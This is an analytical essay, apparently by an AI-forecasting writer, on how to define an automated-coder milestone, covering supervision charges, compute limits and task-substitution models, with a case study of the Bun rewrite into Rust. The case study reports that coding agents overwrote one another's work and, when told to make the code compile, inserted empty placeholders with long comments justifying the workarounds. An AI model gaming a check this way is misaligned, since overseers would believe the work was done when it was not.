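Suppose an AI system can do all 70 FTE of coding but needs an hour of expert help for every ten hours of engineering it replaces, or 7 FTE of help in total. Under the task rule, seven of the fifty engineers provide that help. Under the job rule, the researchers provide it from the 15 FTE they used to spend coding. The company loses no research or management time under either rule, so the system passes even if it would have stalled without help. If supervision is unlimited, a weak system passes as easily as a strong one, provided that enough capable people remain to help it.

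Banning all supervision would be unfair to the AI, because human engineers need direction too. In the human-only company, researchers explain what they want and managers set priorities. The test should allow the AI-only company the same hours of direction without penalty. Any further help should come out of its staff's remaining hours, leaving them less time for research. This works because the hours rule has already removed their spare time.

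This charge can be severe. Kwa's square-root rule gives coding and research equal weight, so the company's research output depends on the product of the two. The human-only company has coding output of 1, by definition, and 15 FTE of research. If the AI produces c times as much coding and needs help at the same rate as before, it uses up 7c FTE of the researchers' time. The AI-only company keeps up if

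c × (15 − 7c) ≥ 15.

No value of c satisfies this, because the left side never rises above about 8. The system fails however fast it codes, since each extra piece of coding uses up more research time. If it needed an hour of help for every twenty hours of engineering, the condition would be c × (15 − 3.5c) ≥ 15, and a system with about 1.6 times the human coders' output would pass. A system can pass only if it needs no more than roughly one hour of help for every nineteen hours of engineering. The nineteen is only illustrative, because the equal weights are a guess and managers could take on some of the load, but a system that needs frequent help still can't make up for it with speed.

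To apply the charge, staff would have to log the time they spend instructing, correcting and checking the AI, then subtract the time they would have spent directing engineers. They should log only time that takes their attention, so an agent running overnight while its supervisor sleeps would add nothing to the total.

### What one engineer did in the Bun port

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a project in which AI did a great deal of work with very little supervision. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, and joined Anthropic when it bought Bun in 2025. In May 2026 he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that had affected Bun. The work took 11 days and about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 copies of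 Claude running at once. Bun's whole test suite passed before he merged the result.

Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. That is around 700 working days, compared with 11 of his own, or about one hour of supervision for every 60 hours of engineering. On the assumptions above, a system that needed so little help across all of a company's engineering would easily meet the threshold. However, Sumner works for the company that sells the model, and the 11 days exclude later repairs. Even if the true ratio were half as good, one hour of supervision would still cover about 30 hours of engineering.

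The three removal rules give different results for Sumner. The job rule removes him, since he is an engineer. The task rule keeps him, because he spent most of the project directing Claude and preferred to fix problems by changing the process that produced the code, not the code itself. The hours rule counts his 11 days as engineering labour, which seems right. He also did some work more directly. A personal web page, *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, counts 88 code changes from his own computer, covering the architecture, the build system and the final merge. These were a tiny share of the more than 6,500 changes, but they included some of the most important decisions.

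Without Sumner, Anthropic would still have had the old code, the model and a test suite with more than a million checks, but not his plan to translate everything at once and keep the original structure so that the team could still maintain the code. It would also have lacked the agents' rulebook, about 600 lines long, which came from three hours he spent working out with Claude how Zig patterns should map to Rust. He then tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448.

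Two minutes into the full run, the agents began interfering with one another's work with version-control commands that affected shared files. Sumner had the workflow changed to forbid the commands. Later, when told to make the code compile, the agents replaced broken functions with empty placeholders and wrote long comments justifying their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. The tests also filled the machine's disk and crashed it several times.

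Another agent could probably have dealt with some of these problems. Agents interfering with each other's files is an obvious failure, and the empty placeholders would eventually have failed the tests. Without Sumner, the port might have finished late and cost much more, or it might have stopped making progress. Nobody has tried the port without Sumner, so it is evidence of what one expert can do with AI, but only weak evidence of what the AI would have done alone.

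The job was also unusually favourable because the old program showed exactly what the new one should do, and the tests could check the result. Redwood Research found that agents perform far better on easily verified software projects like this than on typical work at AI companies. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the newsletter writer Gergely adds that anyone repeating it would need a very robust test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the codebase very well, but in the imaginary company, the people who know the codebase best have just left.

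Some of Sumner's contribution could be supplied in advance next time. Anthropic has turned his and Krieger's methods into a six-step procedure with ready-made prompts. Most of the human hours go into writing and testing the rulebook, and the later steps need progressively less judgement. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also expects straightforward improvements in the software that organises agents to make the agents considerably more useful. A procedure that comes with the AI system is part of the system, so the test should count against the AI-only company only the expert help that each new project still needs, not the work of the engineers who wrote the procedure or trained the model.

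### When people cannot review all the code

At most software companies, a second engineer reads each change before it goes into the shared codebase. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, most of it written by Claude, and that human code review has become a bottleneck. The company explains this with Amdahl's law, the computing principle that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit its overall pace. The problem seems to extend beyond Anthropic, as Gergely lists concern about a massive increase in code review load as a new trend.

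Suppose that reviewing code takes up 7 of the imaginary company's 70 FTE of coding. The test requires only the same rate of progress, but even at the old volume of code, the researchers would have to find 7 FTE to review code they had neither written nor planned. That is the same burden as an hour of help for every ten hours of engineering, and with that much help needed, no coding speed was enough to pass. If the AI wrote eight times as much code and people reviewed each line with the same care, review would take 56 FTE, almost twice the staff time that remains under the hours rule. An AI-only company with a person reading every change would therefore fail the test almost regardless of how good its AI was.

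So AI systems would have to do most of the reviewing. In the Bun port, at least two copies of Claude checked each piece of work. They were told to assume the code was wrong, and they couldn't see the reasoning of the copy that wrote it. They caught serious memory errors in code that had compiled successfully. Sumner could not read a million new lines carefully, so he compared a sample with the original and checked that the reviewers were catching real discrepancies. Even so, the reviewers and the tests missed 19 known regressions, where something that had worked before the port stopped working. The team has since fixed them.

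Anthropic now runs an automated reviewer on proposed changes to its own codebase. In a test on old code, the company found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Engineers had missed these bugs, so the result shows that AI review can usefully supplement human review. It is weak evidence of how many bugs would get through if the engineers stopped reviewing, because the bugs they had already caught never caused an incident and so were not in the sample.

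A company might keep human approval for reasons other than speed, such as not trusting an AI system to approve changes to the code that trains its successor. If the test imposed that policy, a capable system could fail because of the company's caution. The test should let the AI-only company choose how much human review to keep. It should count the review hours against the company, and any time later lost to bugs against the company's speed.

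## How much computing power the AI system may use

An AI system that replaces engineers uses computing power as well as expert help. Suppose a company needs so many copies of a mediocre system to match its engineers' output of useful code that the copies occupy every chip it has. The company could not run the experiments the code was written for, and progress would stop. This system would still pass a test of coding alone with no limit on compute. Almost any system that could do every coding task, however slowly and wastefully, would also pass, so passing would mean very little.

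The AI Futures Project therefore allows the system 5% of the company's compute for coding. It allows only 1% for research taste, because people at AI companies put less labour into choosing experiments than into coding. That supports a larger share for coding, but not a ratio of five to one, since in the imaginary company of 100 staff, coding took 70 full-time equivalents and everything else took 30. An AI system also doesn't have to divide its compute the way people divide their time. It might need a few pages of reasoning to choose between two experiments, but thousands of steps to program one. The December post doesn't explain why the coding share is 5% and not 2% or 10%.

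The limit can change the date of the milestone. In the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a cross-post of the December post, a reader imagined an automated coder that arrived in 2031 but was too expensive to use until 2035. One of the forecasters replied that, by their definition, the automated coder would arrive in 2035, and the 2031 system would be "a very expensive replication of AC abilities". The forecaster added that once AI can do something at great expense, the cost tends to fall very quickly; the reader had suggested 90% a year for a fixed level of ability. At that rate, a system that needed half the company's compute would need only 5% a year later, and raising the limit from 5% to 10% would bring the milestone forward by less than four months.

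### What a larger share buys

In the AI Futures model, the coding labour an AI system supplies is proportional to the compute it runs on. A system that supplies half the labour needed at 5% of compute would supply all of it at 10%, so it would fail the test as written but pass one that allowed twice as much compute.

Under the model's square-root rule for extra engineers, though, a system that supplied half the engineers' labour would code at 71% of their speed. A system that coded at half their speed would supply only a quarter of their labour, and would need 20% of the company's compute to match them. Extra compute does not help with tasks that the system cannot do at all, because the model sets its output on those tasks to zero however many copies are running. The size of the compute share therefore matters only for a system that can already do every task, but inefficiently.

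Doubling an AI system's compute may not double its useful work. METR (2026) compared what people and agents achieve for the same money on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that each 1% improvement took a person about 16 hours, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR then gave agents a record from March 2026 to improve on. The agents had continuous access to four machines full of AI chips, and METR allowed several runs to cost more than $10,000.

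GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real improvement; their apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did speed up the training. But METR estimated that the agents' "expenditure horizons", the budgets above which people would achieve more than the agents for the same money, were between zero and $3,000. METR's explanation is that agents can find only some kinds of improvement, and once those run out, spending more achieves very little.

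If coding agents at an AI company behaved like this, raising their share of the company's compute from 5% to 10% would add much less than it does in the model. The fall-off is probably milder for ordinary coding, because the speedrun depends heavily on new ideas and contributors have already found the easy ones. METR's estimates of the cost of the human work are also very rough, and companies have released stronger models since. Still, the assumption of proportional gains looks optimistic, especially for a system that needs many times the allowance to match the engineers.

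### What the experiments lose

Compute that runs AI coders can't run experiments. A reader who had discussed the AI Futures model with its authors summarised its equations in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. Experiment throughput, X, which is roughly how much experimental work the company gets through, depends on experiment compute, C, and coding labour, L:

X = [w × (C^0.65)^−0.155 + (1 − w) × (L^0.5)^−0.155]^(−1/0.155)

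Here w is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. The power of 0.65 gives compute diminishing returns, so doubling the number of chips multiplies the compute term by about 1.57. The power of 0.5 is the square-root rule for labour.

Economists call this a constant-elasticity formula because one input is equally easy to replace with the other at every level. The exponent of −0.155 makes compute and labour slight complements, so each is somewhat more useful when the other is plentiful. Because the exponent is negative, throughput falls to zero when experiment compute does, no matter how much code there is. At an exponent of zero, the formula would be the Cobb-Douglas function METR uses in its simpler timelines model, where a given percentage cut in compute always reduces progress by a fixed percentage.

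Giving up 5% of experiment compute multiplies the compute term by 0.95^0.65, or about 0.967, a fall of only 3.3%. Giving up 20% lowers it by about 13.5%. The effect on throughput also depends on w. The table uses equal weights for illustration and assumes that the AI system exactly matches the engineers' coding labour. The last column gives the coding labour the AI system would need to supply to make up for the lost experiments.

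| Experiment compute given up | Fall in the compute term | Fall in throughput | Coding labour needed to break even (engineers = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.07 |
| 10% | 6.6% | 3.4% | 1.15 |
| 20% | 13.5% | 7.0% | 1.35 |
| 50% | 36% | 20% | 2.6 |

These losses matter only if the human-only company can use the chips that the AI would have occupied. The definition doesn't specify whether it can. If both companies have the same chips for experiments, 5% of the human-only company's compute sits idle. A real company that stopped using AI coders would give those chips to its researchers, so the fairer test lets the human-only company use them. The AI system must then supply 7% more coding labour than the engineers did, which is small compared with the other uncertainties. The ambiguity would matter much more with an allowance of 50%, where the same choice would change the required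 labour by a factor of 2.6.

The correction is larger if the AI's chips all come out of the experiments' share, because AI companies also need compute for training runs and customers. If experiments normally get 40% of a company's chips, and the AI coders use 5% of the company's chips, all taken from experiments, then experiments lose an eighth of their compute. The compute term falls by about 8%, so the system has to supply 19% more coding labour than the engineers to make up for it.

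The weights are very uncertain as well. According to the same summary, the forecasters' 90% range for research speed with unlimited coding labour is 2 to 201 times the normal rate. Equal weights imply a limit of about 87 times the normal rate. If compute had 80% of the weight, the limit would be about 4 times, and it would be much harder to make up for lost experiments by writing more code.

### Why the shares are fixed

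The AI Futures model divides compute between training, experiments and AI coders in fixed percentages. A company would adjust the split to go as fast as possible, and a reader asked in the comments why the model doesn't do the same. A member of the team behind the model replied that they would have liked more time for the question, but had expected it to affect the results less than other things.

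The author had also become confused about what "optimal" should mean. If a company wants the best AI model at the end of the year, it should put all its computing power into experiments at first, then switch all of it to training at some point. But the author thought it seemed unnatural to model progress around such deadlines, and proposed a simpler check. If the split were optimal, moving one chip from the AI coders to the experiments would leave the speed of software progress unchanged, because a chip would be worth the same in either use. The author suspected that the model would fail this check.

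The formula suggests that the 5% limit makes the test stricter, sometimes much stricter, than letting the company choose how much compute to give its AI coders. If an AI-only company divides its compute only between coders and experiments, and labour and compute have equal weight, the best share for the coders is around 40%. At that share, the company could match a human-only company that spent all its compute on experiments, even if the AI would supply only a quarter of the engineers' labour with 5% of the compute. If compute has 80% of the weight, the best share is about 15%, and the AI would need to supply about 80% of the engineers' labour with 5% of the compute for the company to match the human-only one at that best share.

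The layoff wording contains no percentage. A company deciding whether to fire its engineers would presumably give the AI whatever share worked best, so in these examples the layoff version could be up to four times easier to pass than the footnote. If the cost of a given ability falls by 90% a year, a fourfold difference equals about seven months of progress.

For a forecasting milestone, fixing the AI system's share of the company's computing power at 5% seems better than letting the company choose the share. A fixed share is easier to check, and it means that a system that passes is reasonably cheap to run as well as capable. A free choice would be more realistic because it better reflects what a company cares about, and it would rule out the absurd case without any limit, as long as the test measured the company's overall progress. But applying it would require agreement on the weights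 and exponents, which are mostly guesses.

### Five per cent in dollars and agents

Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing contains some of the best public figures on a frontier company's compute. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, almost four times as much as a year earlier. Serving paying customers accounted for $2.38 billion of this. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access cost at most $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

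At its first-half rate, Anthropic would spend about $17.9 billion a year on compute, and 5% of that is roughly $900 million. The equivalent for OpenAI, based on its compute commitment for 2026, was $2.5 billion. The definition applies the 5% to the company's whole compute supply. If it applied only to compute for training, research and internal use, Anthropic's allowance would be about $600 million.

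At METR's rate of $150 an hour, an engineer costs $300,000 for a working year of 2,000 hours, so $900 million would pay for 3,000 engineers. Frontier companies may well pay much more. At $1 million each, the same money would pay for 900 engineers.

A small percentage of a company's compute could run anything from a few hundred AI agents to a million very fast ones. The number the allowance would pay for depends on what an agent costs to run. The reader who worried about expensive AI cited an argument by the philosopher Toby Ord that some models now cost nearly as much per hour as people. The allowance would keep nearly 700 agents running day and night at $150 an hour each, or nearly 7,000 at $15. The compute forecast for AI 2027 predicted that by the end of 2027, after large gains in efficiency, a leading company would use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies at 50 times human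 thinking speed.

Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether its coding agents already use more than 5% of its compute, because the company treats compute as a single resource shared across all its work, and the published figures combine internal use with training and research. Anthropic has a strong incentive to use more if more would help. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer Zvi interprets the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and notes that Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

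### Future compute and rented compute

Five per cent of Anthropic's compute will soon be much more than it is now. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company's five largest compute deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver everything. Five per cent of that is about $5.2 billion, or 29% of what Anthropic currently spends on compute.

The present-day condition keeps the compute allowance at today's size, but the forecasting model still requires a projection of compute growth, because that growth affects how soon a capable enough system arrives. In August 2026, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters said that the group had not updated these projections since December and that he now expected more investment in AI infrastructure, which would be a reason to expect the milestone sooner.

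The definition also doesn't specify whether compute from outside providers counts. Rented chips should count, because otherwise the allowance would depend on how a company finances its data centres. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that Anthropic buys computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

A harder case is a company that buys its AI coding from a rival and pays by the token, the small unit of text that models read and write. It uses none of its own chips, so if outside compute didn't count, it could buy unlimited coding labour without exceeding the limit. Counting the whole bill as compute would be too harsh, because Anthropic keeps about 85 cents of every dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers. At that average margin, $900 million spent on Claude would use only about $130 million of compute. The best rule would count the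 provider's compute at cost, as though the company were running the system itself.

### Comparing AI spending with payroll

In a comment on the AI Futures Project's early 2026 update, a reader proposed comparing a company's AI spending with its payroll. The reader called layoffs a terrible measure because labour law affects them so much, and argued that a company whose spending on tokens approaches its spending on engineers' salaries must value AI coders as much as human ones. An accountant could check this comparison, unlike the 5% test.

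However, the two thresholds can be far apart. A company with 1,000 engineers at $300,000 each has an engineering payroll of $300 million. If it had Anthropic's compute budget, its spending on AI coding would match that payroll at 1.7% of compute, perhaps with agents that could not finish a project without help. If the engineers were paid $1 million each, spending would match payroll at 5.6% of compute. The result would depend as much on pay and company size as on the AI's ability.

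The payroll measure could also miss an automated coder. If a system could replace all 1,000 engineers for $50 million a year, the company might never spend $300 million on it. Falling prices make this more likely, because the company's spending can fall while the AI improves.

It is also unclear whether a company's AI spending should include the experiments that its agents run, or only the cost of running the agents. In METR's speedrun tests, experiments made up around 70–90% of the cost of most runs, so including them could make the total three to ten times as high. METR thinks its setup was probably inefficient, but an AI company's agents would also run many experiments. The 5% allowance avoids this problem because it covers only the AI system itself.

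The expenditure horizon is a better dollar-based measure because it compares what people and agents achieve with the same budget. Like the automated coder test, it compares people working alone with AI working alone. The horizon is the budget at which people overtake agents. It should rise as agents improve, until people no longer overtake them at any budget and the horizon is undefined. METR says that if this happened across frontier AI research, it would satisfy many definitions of automated AI research, including Cotra's parity. But the method needs a problem with a numerical score and fairly steady progress, and much of a company's engineering has neither.

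Spending could still be useful supporting evidence if companies published the share of compute that their own coding agents use. Anthropic says customers want more compute than it has, so giving a chip to an internal agent means not using it to earn revenue or run an experiment. If the agents' share rose from 2% to 10% while chips were still scarce, that would be good evidence that the company valued the agents' work more than before, but not that the agents could do it without engineers.

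## Why passing the test does not make engineers redundant

An AI system can pass the test without making engineers redundant because it may be good at different parts of the job than they are. The AI Futures model represents this by dividing coding into tasks and letting AI be strong at some and useless at others. In such a model, an AI system working alone can exactly match the engineers working alone, yet a company that has both would lose almost all its coding output if it gave up either one.

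### Coding as a range of tasks

On any one task, the model simply adds the labour of engineers and AI together. The comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* include the equation. For task i, it is

G_i = h_i + η_i × c_i

Here h_i is the engineers' labour on the task, and c_i is the compute the AI uses on it. The AI's efficiency, η (eta), converts compute into an equivalent amount of engineers' labour, and G_i is the total. For example, ten engineers could fix the code that feeds data to a model, or five engineers could do it with enough compute to replace the other five, or AI could do it alone.

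The AI's efficiency at a task is zero until its effective compute reaches the level the task requires. Efficiency then jumps to a starting value and rises by the same factor with each doubling of effective compute. Harder tasks require more effective compute, so at any given time AI may do some tasks far more efficiently than people and be unable to do others.

The model then combines the tasks into total coding labour, L, which is the same L that appears in the formula for experiments:

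L = (average of G_i^−2 over all tasks)^(−1/2)

With an exponent of −2, a shortage of labour on one task lowers L much more than a surplus on another raises it. Suppose a company has one unit of labour on every task, so that L is 1. If it then doubles the labour on half its tasks and halves it on the rest, its total labour rises by 25%, but L falls to 0.69.

Like the formula for experiments, this one has a constant elasticity. An exponent of −2 corresponds to an elasticity of one third, so if one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, the company does only about 0.33% more of it relative to the other. The economists Jones and Tonetti use the same structure to study automation across the American economy, with machines and workers as perfect substitutes within each task. They call the tasks "weak links". If a company had an infinite supply of every task but one, that task would still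 limit its output.

The AI Futures model assumes that the company assigns its engineers and compute to tasks in whatever way produces the most. It leaves out the time engineers would spend explaining work to the AI and checking it. One of the forecasters called this approach standard in economics "but not necessarily good". He or she would have preferred to model how engineers delegate work to agents and review it, but the team ran out of time.

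### A company that just passes

In an invented example, a company's engineers produce an output of 1 when they work without AI and are spread evenly over all coding tasks. The company also has an AI system with a fixed compute allowance. If the company spreads that compute evenly over the same tasks, the AI does the work of 100 such workforces on 90% of them, such as writing experiment code and tests. On the other 10%, such as working out why a large training run has stalled, it does the work of only 0.034 of a workforce.

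With compute spread evenly, the AI alone would produce only about 0.11, because the hard tasks hold everything up. An AI-only company would therefore move about 96% of the compute to the hard tasks. This raises the AI's labour on each of them to about a third of what the engineers would supply, and the remaining 4% of the compute still gives each easy task almost five times what the engineers would. In the formula, the average is

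0.9 × 4.67^−2 + 0.1 × 0.326^−2 ≈ 0.98

and raising that to the power −1/2 gives an output of about 1. The AI just matches the engineers, so it passes the test.

A company with both would do something quite different. It would put all its engineers on the hard tasks, so that each hard task got ten times as much of their labour as before, and use all the AI's compute on the easy ones. Its output would be

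(0.9 × 111^−2 + 0.1 × 10^−2)^(−1/2) ≈ 30.5

If this company fired its engineers, its coding output would fall from about 30 to 1, a loss of about 97%. Giving up the AI would cause the same loss. The company would be indifferent between these two disastrous choices, as the layoff wording requires.

If the AI cannot do the hard tasks at all, the combined company's output does not change, because it was not using AI on those tasks. But the AI-only company's output falls to zero. The table shows what happens at other levels of ability on the hard tasks, with the AI's ability on the easy tasks held at 100 workforces.

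| AI's ability on the hard tasks (workforces, compute spread evenly) | AI-only output | Combined output | Output lost by firing the engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30.5 | 100% |
| 0.017 | 0.5 | 30.5 | 98% |
| 0.034 (just passes) | 1.0 | 30.5 | 97% |
| 0.34 | 8 | 32 | 75% |
| 3 | 37 | 50 | 25% |
| 100 | 100 | 101 | 1% |

Over the first four rows, the AI goes from failing completely to producing eight times as much as the engineers, while combined output rises by only about 5%. A company that measured its coding uplift could see about 30x in any of these cases. It would learn almost nothing about the ability that decides the test, because its engineers would be covering for the AI's weakness.

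The AI would have to supply the labour of three workforces on the hard tasks to bring the loss from firing the engineers down to 25%, the figure that Cotra's milestone uses for a company's entire technical staff. This would take almost 90 times the ability it had when it first passed the test. Engineers never become completely redundant in this model, because their labour always adds something to a task. In the last row, though, they add only 1%, and a real company might well lose more than that by coordinating with them.

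### Uplift at the threshold

In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, coding uplift at the threshold is 32x in the full AI Futures model's median case, and Kokotajlo uses 20x for a simpler extrapolation. The invented company's 30x is close to both, but this doesn't support either figure, because other AI systems could narrowly pass the test with much lower or higher uplift.

If an AI system exactly matched the engineers on every task, it would pass with an uplift of only 2x. The uplift can't be lower than this, because the engineers and the AI could always work separately and add their output together. If the AI instead did the work of 100 workforces on half the tasks and 0.37 of a workforce on the other half, it would still only match the engineers overall, but the uplift would be 3.7x. If the hard tasks were only 1% of the total and the AI did them at about a thousandth of the engineers'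 rate, the uplift would be about 100x. All three systems are equally productive alone, but their uplifts differ because some have a small area of great weakness, which a few engineers can make up for.

A parameter in the August model represents this unevenness by setting whether a long tail of hard tasks remains after AI can do most of the others, or whether AI learns to do nearly everything at about the same time. A longer tail should mean a higher uplift at the threshold. The 32x figure follows from this parameter and the model's other settings, and the forecasters do not choose it directly.

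Kokotajlo's figure is lower because, he argues, the full model does not allow for AI that does coding tasks less efficiently than people. In METR's description of the model, AI is already somewhat faster than human coders when it first becomes able to do a task, so it never does the task badly. A real system might do a task badly for years, but by spending more compute on its worst tasks, as the invented AI does, it could match the engineers before it was good at everything. The uplift would then be lower. The adjustment is therefore in the right direction, but the choice of 20x over 10x or 25x seems to be a judgement.

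In the August update, another of the forecasters, Brendan Halstead, suggests that the hard tasks might turn out to be "epistemics and alignment", roughly an AI's ability to judge what is true and its tendency to do what people intended, and that these may delay the automated coder. Problems with both have already reduced uplift, so the current trend partly reflects them. But if epistemics and alignment improve more slowly than technical skill, he expects that uplift growth could slow. Similarly, the invented company's output cannot rise above about 32 as long as the engineers have to do all the hard tasks themselves, however good the AI becomes at everything else.

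### More engineers or faster engineers

Total coding labour, L, measures parallel uplift. An L of 30 means that the company gets as much done as if it had 30 times as many engineers. Serial uplift is the equivalent increase in the speed of the original engineers. The model's square-root rule for extra engineers converts one into the other:

serial uplift ≈ (parallel uplift)^0.5

A parallel uplift of 100x is therefore equivalent to engineers who work ten times as fast.

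| Figure for the threshold | If it is parallel uplift, serial uplift is | If it is serial uplift, parallel uplift is |
|---|---|---|
| 20x | 4.5x | 400x |
| 32x | 5.7x | 1,024x |

The August update doesn't specify which kind of uplift its figures refer to. It calls uplift a "speedup factor" and draws on surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated their own productivity, both of which suggest serial uplift. But in early 2026 one of the forecasters explained that the model's estimate for current AI was of parallel uplift, meaning that having the AI was like having more engineers.

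*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* also supports the parallel reading. With Kokotajlo's settings, the December model reached the automated coder in 2029 but did not reach a serial uplift of 10x until May 2030. Serial uplift at the threshold was therefore below 10x, which fits 5.7x but not 32x. The model has changed since then, so this is only indirect evidence, but 32x is probably a parallel uplift. If so, comparing it with employees' estimates of their own speed would confuse parallel uplift with serial uplift. By the square-root rule, an engineer who works twice as fast with AI is worth four engineers, so the same AI would have a serial uplift of 2x and a parallel uplift of 4x.

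The choice of unit changes how much of the work AI must take over. Suppose AI does a share f of the tasks so cheaply that they cost nothing, and engineers do the rest. They can then put 1/(1 − f) times as much labour into each remaining task, and the formula gives

parallel uplift = (1 − f)^(−1.5)

AI has to take over about 90% of coding tasks to produce a parallel uplift of 32x. A serial uplift of 32x requires about 99%, which leaves engineers with about 1% of the tasks instead of 10%.

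Neither kind of uplift measures how much faster the whole company gets, because it still has to wait for its chips. The invented company's parallel uplift of 30x becomes a serial uplift of 5.5x. If coding and compute have equal weight in the formula for experiments, the company runs only about 2.2 times as many experiments as it would without AI. If it fired its engineers, it would lose 97% of its coding labour but about 55% of its experiments. METR's simpler model calculates research progress directly from labour, raised to a power between roughly 0.1 and 0.35, so 30 times as much labour makes research 1.4 to 3.3 times as fast.

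The square-root rule is also a simplification. It applies the same penalty for working in parallel to a large staff and a large number of AI agents, although agents can copy one another's knowledge and work to a common plan more easily than people can. When a reader suggested that AI coders might coordinate better, one of the forecasters agreed that people and AIs should ideally have different penalties. With a smaller penalty for AIs, a system could match the engineers' speed with less labour than they supply. However, agents working on the Bun port interfered with one another's files within minutes of starting.

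The penalty may also change over time. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats the tools for dividing work, coordinating it and combining the results as a separate input to progress. If these tools are scarce, adding researchers or agents achieves little. The article's example is Anthropic's agent teams, which let one project use more compute at once. Better tools would raise serial uplift even if the AI supplied no more labour, so a fixed exponent of 0.5 probably won't stay accurate for long.

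### Whether AI will ever do every task

A single task that AI cannot do reduces AI-only output to zero, so it matters whether the automation curve levels off at 105%, as in the AI Futures model, or never quite reaches 100%, as in METR's note.

The METR note also assumes that extra work on one task cannot make up for missing work on another. When AI can do a share f of the work, labour becomes 1/(1 − f) times as productive, so automating 99% of the work makes it 100 times as productive. But output is zero unless people do the remaining 1%. Taken literally, the model implies that no AI system will ever pass the automated coder test. The note therefore uses 99% automation as its milestone. It forecasts 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035 even without full automation, so a company could change greatly without ever having an automated coder.

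METR's curve has some logic behind it. Once AI does more than half the work, each further step in capability automates the same fraction of what is left. If a step cuts the remaining work from 10% to 5%, the next cuts it to about 2.5%, and so on without ever reaching zero.

The AI Futures Project objects to this ceiling on the grounds that people would always remain better at some important tasks, but it doesn't distinguish being worse at a task from being unable to do it. The invented AI passes the test even though it is about 30 times worse than the engineers on a tenth of the tasks. An automated coder could therefore exist even if people always remained better at some coding tasks. Only a task that AI could not do at any reasonable cost would prevent it. In the AI Futures model, being worse at a task is almost the same as being unable to do it, because AI either can't do a task or does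 it faster than people.

In practice, an AI is usually weak at a task rather than completely unable to do it. An agent that finds the cause of a stalled training run one time in fifty can try again, provided it can find out when it has failed. If the invented AI's ability on the hard tasks were ten times lower, at 0.0034 of a workforce, the AI-only company would fail the test but still produce about 11% as much as the engineers. Total inability is more likely where nobody can check the result, because more attempts would then only produce more wrong answers.

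Even if the ceiling should be above 100%, the objection does not show how far above. The exact height matters because an S-shaped curve is nearly flat at the top. A curve that levels off at 105% crosses 100% about 95% of the way up, while one that levels off at 101% crosses it 99% of the way up. METR measures steepness by how many times effective compute must multiply to take automation from 50% to 73%, and puts the figure between 4.5 and 67. If coding follows a similarly steep curve, lowering the ceiling from 105% to 101% means the automated coder needs 11 to 860 times as much effective compute.

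The choice of 105% as the ceiling affects the forecast much more in the main August version of the model, which the forecasters now prefer, than in the December version. In the December version, they estimated the effective compute needed for an automated coder from time horizons and set the automation curve to reach 100% there, so the ceiling could change the curve's shape but not the level of capability required. In the August version, they fit the curve to current uplift and its growth rate, then read off the point where AI can do everything, so the ceiling also affects the level required.

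Full automation also removes the limit engineers place on output. At 99% automation, parallel uplift can't exceed 1,000x under the AI Futures formula, or 100x under METR's, because the same engineers still have to do the last 1%. Once AI can do that too, coding labour can keep growing with compute and efficiency, however few engineers there are.

### How well one task can make up for another

The choice of −2 as the exponent affects whether a given AI system passes. METR's assumption of no substitution is stricter, and its note describes the assumption as deliberately conservative. An exponent of −1 would make substitution somewhat easier. The table shows the same hypothetical AI system under each assumption, with its compute and the engineers always allocated where they are most productive.

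| Substitution between coding tasks | AI-only output | Combined output | Output lost by firing the engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (METR) | 0.34 | 10 | 97% |
| Exponent of −2 (AI Futures) | 1.0 | 30 | 97% |
| Exponent of −1 | 2.5 | 55 | 95% |

The AI clearly fails the test if there is no substitution and passes easily if the exponent is −1. But firing the engineers reduces the company's output by at least 95% in every case, so the claim that an AI can match the engineers without making them redundant depends much less on the exponent than the test result does.

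Kwa's July 2026 analysis offers some evidence about how well coding can substitute for the rest of a researcher's work. It starts from the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic. If the two kinds of work were perfect complements, each piece of code would require a fixed amount of other work. Researchers who once spent half their time coding could then at most double their code, however fast the AI was, because the other work would fill all their time. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, AI would have to speed up coding about 114 times to produce eight times the code, and researchers would spend only 3.5% of their time coding.

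Kwa finds both numbers implausible and concludes that the elasticity is at least 0.5, which corresponds to an exponent of −1. AI Futures uses an elasticity of one third between coding tasks, which would be below Kwa's minimum if it applied between coding and other research. It could still be right for tasks within coding. A researcher can make up for less thinking about each experiment by running more of them, but an excellent data loader can't make up for a broken optimiser. Kwa's minimum would be lower if AI had made the code longer without making it do more.

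### Code that nobody would have written before

The model divides a fixed range of work between people and AI, but in practice AI also widens that range. Kwa gives examples from METR, where staff have used AI to write code that nobody would have written by hand, including a tool that draws the dependencies between all the tasks in a project and code that redid a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check.

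Kwa argues that such code must be worth something. If AI lets a person write it 25 times as fast, and she chooses to spend an hour on it instead of on ordinary coding, it must be worth at least 1/25 as much as ordinary code that would take as long to write by hand. This assumes that people spend their time sensibly, which Kwa himself doubts.

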